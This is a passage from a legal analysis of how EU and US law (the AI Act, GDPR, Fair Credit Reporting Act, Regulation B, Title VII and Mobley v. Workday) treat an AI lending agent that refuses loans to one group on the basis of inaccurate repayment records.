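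The lender's table is input data, because the agent fetches a figure from it for each decision. Article 26(4) therefore applies, and it requires input data to be representative but doesn't mention errors. Article 10 would cover the table only if someone had also used it to train or test the agent. The table includes all 1,000 of group B's borrowers, so it is representative in terms of who is in it. A regulator could argue that a table showing 68% repayment does not represent a group that repaid 80%. But Article 10 lists representativeness and freedom from errors separately, and Article 26(4) repeats only representativeness, which favours reading the requirement as being about who is in the table.

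Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, hiring and benefits. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an agent released in early 2027 without falling under Article 26(4), even if the lender's records became very inaccurate.

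The Omnibus also changed when an organisation may use sensitive data to look for bias. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally forbids processing "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not among them, so an audit like Amsterdam's, which compared men with women and Dutch with non-Dutch applicants, doesn't need special permission.

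The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a, in force since July 2026, extends this exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the European Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers restored the strict one.

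Two of the other conditions would complicate an audit of the lender. No other party may have access to the sensitive data, which could rule out an outside auditor. The lender must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, which would make it harder to check whether the bias came back. Article 4a also permits deployers to look for bias but does not require them to.

### Accuracy and correction under the GDPR

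The GDPR fills much of the gap that Article 26(4) leaves. It already applies, and it covers personal data whether or not an AI system reads it. Under its accuracy principle, an organisation must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. Accuracy depends on what the organisation uses the data for, so a record could be accurate enough for sending bills but too unreliable for refusing loans.

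People can also use the right to rectification to have their records corrected or completed, normally within a month. For example, a borrower can have a missing repayment added. The borrower can ask the lender to stop using a disputed entry while the lender checks it. After correcting an entry, the lender must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

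These rights cover data about an identifiable person. The 68% figure describes a group, so if the agent saved it as a note, no borrower could demand that the lender correct the note. Borrowers could only demand corrections to their own rows in the table the figure came from.

### Credit reports in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its closest counterpart for lending is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers the reports that credit bureaus and similar companies supply for decisions about credit, insurance and jobs. A bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. A lender that refuses someone because of a report must name the bureau and tell the person that they have the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. The bureau then usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and must correct or delete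 anything it can't verify. The company that supplied the disputed entry must investigate too.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court limited who can seek damages over false records. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had compared only first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked many innocent people as possible matches. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people, but the Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages for the false matches, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. It held that a false entry that stayed in the company's own files had caused no concrete harm.

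The Act leaves a larger gap for operational databases. A company's records of its own dealings with a customer are not a credit report, so the Act doesn't cover the lender's table when the lender's own agent reads it. The Act's duties begin if the lender sends the false defaults to a credit bureau. Other laws give correction rights for particular products, such as credit cards and mortgages.

### Laws about unequal results

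Discrimination law looks at decisions instead of records. In a disparate impact case under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, applicants first show that a practice causes a gap between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. An employer would struggle to defend a practice based on false records, because they are a poor guide to who can do the job.

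The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 to decide when a gap in hiring deserved attention. An impact ratio below 0.8 was generally evidence of a problem, but the guidelines recognized that a smaller gap could be unlawful and a larger one could be due to chance. The rule was never a legal limit, and it applied to employment rather than lending.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test automated hiring tools every year and to publish impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Candidates can ask what type of data a tool uses and where the data came from, but nobody has to check whether the data are accurate. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per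 violation per day. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that state auditors had found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city had found only one among the same companies.

#### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over hiring software concerns Workday, whose tools compare job applications with vacancies. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court let the case continue because employers had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. That would make Workday the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on their behalf. The tools are not AI agents as this report uses the term, but the case may help determine when a vendor is liable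 for decisions made with its product.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have held the same, according to HR Dive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the judge let the claims proceed and refused Workday an immediate appeal in July 2026.

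On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the collective action and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that used the features as from nearly 500 that didn't. It also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. A log of whom the software scored and a record of the applicants' ages could have settled two of these points.

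#### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2024 the Justice Department and other federal agencies issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights*, which listed unrepresentative and erroneous datasets among the sources of unlawful discrimination by automated systems. But in April 2025 an executive order told the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order cannot repeal Title VII, so rejected applicants can still bring their own suits against employers.

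In lending, the government changed the rules as well as their enforcement. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in credit, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. For decades, Regulation B recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using the test in supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intent.

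The bureau says the Act bans only intentional discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations, which sued in May, argue that the Act itself permits disparate impact claims and that the bureau can't remove them. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit on 29 October.

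Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) offers another argument for the rule, that the old approach relied on broad theories without demonstrable causation. This criticism is fair when a case rests only on a gap in approval rates, but it is weaker when the case concerns inherited bias, because an audit with corrected records can demonstrate causation.

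Disparate impact claims remain available under other laws. The Supreme Court has accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, so the plaintiffs complain that lenders now face different standards under the two laws, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026). RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact in lending. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which could help an auditor replay past decisions.

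### Measuring groups without favouring them

An organisation must compare groups to find inherited bias, but the law restricts how it may act on what it finds. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex. Title VII forbids employers from adjusting test scores or setting different cutoffs by race, sex, religion or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well. Before an employer discards results for such a reason, it needs strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case.

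Supporters of these limits argue that everyone should face the same rule. According to the 2025 executive order, liability for unequal results also all but forces businesses to consider race. Critics answer that the same rule treats people differently when its inputs are wrong for one group, and that an organisation that never compares groups is unlikely to notice the errors. Regulation B allows some of these comparisons, because it limits asking borrowers about race but makes an exception for lenders testing their own compliance.

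The same dispute surrounds special purpose credit programs, which offer loans to groups that have lacked access to credit. The 2026 rule stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. In *NFHA Statement Condemning Federal Rollback of Special Purpose Credit Programs*, Smith (2026) objects that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself authorises such programs.

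Correcting a factual error avoids most of this conflict. If the lender restores every payment that its faulty channel lost, the correction depends on how people paid, and it would apply equally to anyone from group A who had used the channel. Lowering the approval threshold for B alone, or showing the agent more favourable examples for B, would treat applicants differently by group and carry a much greater legal risk.

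### Who answers for the lost repayments?

Suppose groups A and B are ethnic groups. The agent's first query looked up the repayment rate for the applicant's group, so the lender used ethnicity to refuse a loan. In the United States this is disparate treatment, which remains unlawful under the revised Regulation B. It would be unlawful even if the 68% figure were correct and nobody at the lender meant to harm group B.

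If the agent had looked up the rate for the applicant's payment channel instead, it would still have refused applicants from B, but under a rule that doesn't use ethnicity. They would then need a disparate impact claim, which Regulation B no longer recognises. The outcome of a federal case could therefore depend on one column name in a query that the agent wrote and no employee had read. The column name would matter less under EU law, which also bans neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify them.

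In both places the lender is the main party responsible, because it chose to base decisions on the table and, under the GDPR, must keep the table accurate. It might recover its losses from the payment company under their contract, but a refused applicant could still hold the lender to account. The developer of the language model had no control over the table. The liability of a vendor that supplied the whole agent is less certain. If *Mobley* succeeds, vendors that take over an organisation's decisions may share liability for discrimination, at least in hiring.

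What a refused applicant could demand depends on whose record is wrong:

| | Past borrower whose repayment is missing | New applicant with no history at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in the EU | Yes | No, because their own record contains no error |
| Correction under the Fair Credit Reporting Act | Only if the error reached a credit bureau | No |
| Explanation and human review in the EU | Yes, because no person made the decision | Yes, for the same reason |
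| Specific reasons for refusal in the US | Yes, at least on request | Yes, at least on request |

The new applicant is in the weakest position, although the error decided their case. They could learn that similar borrowers had a low recorded repayment rate, but they have no right to inspect those borrowers' records and no easy way to discover that the rate was wrong. A complaint from one past borrower would not help them either. The table shows 680 repayments, and the agent needs 750 before it approves anyone from B, so at least 70 of the 120 affected borrowers would have to notice the error and have it corrected.
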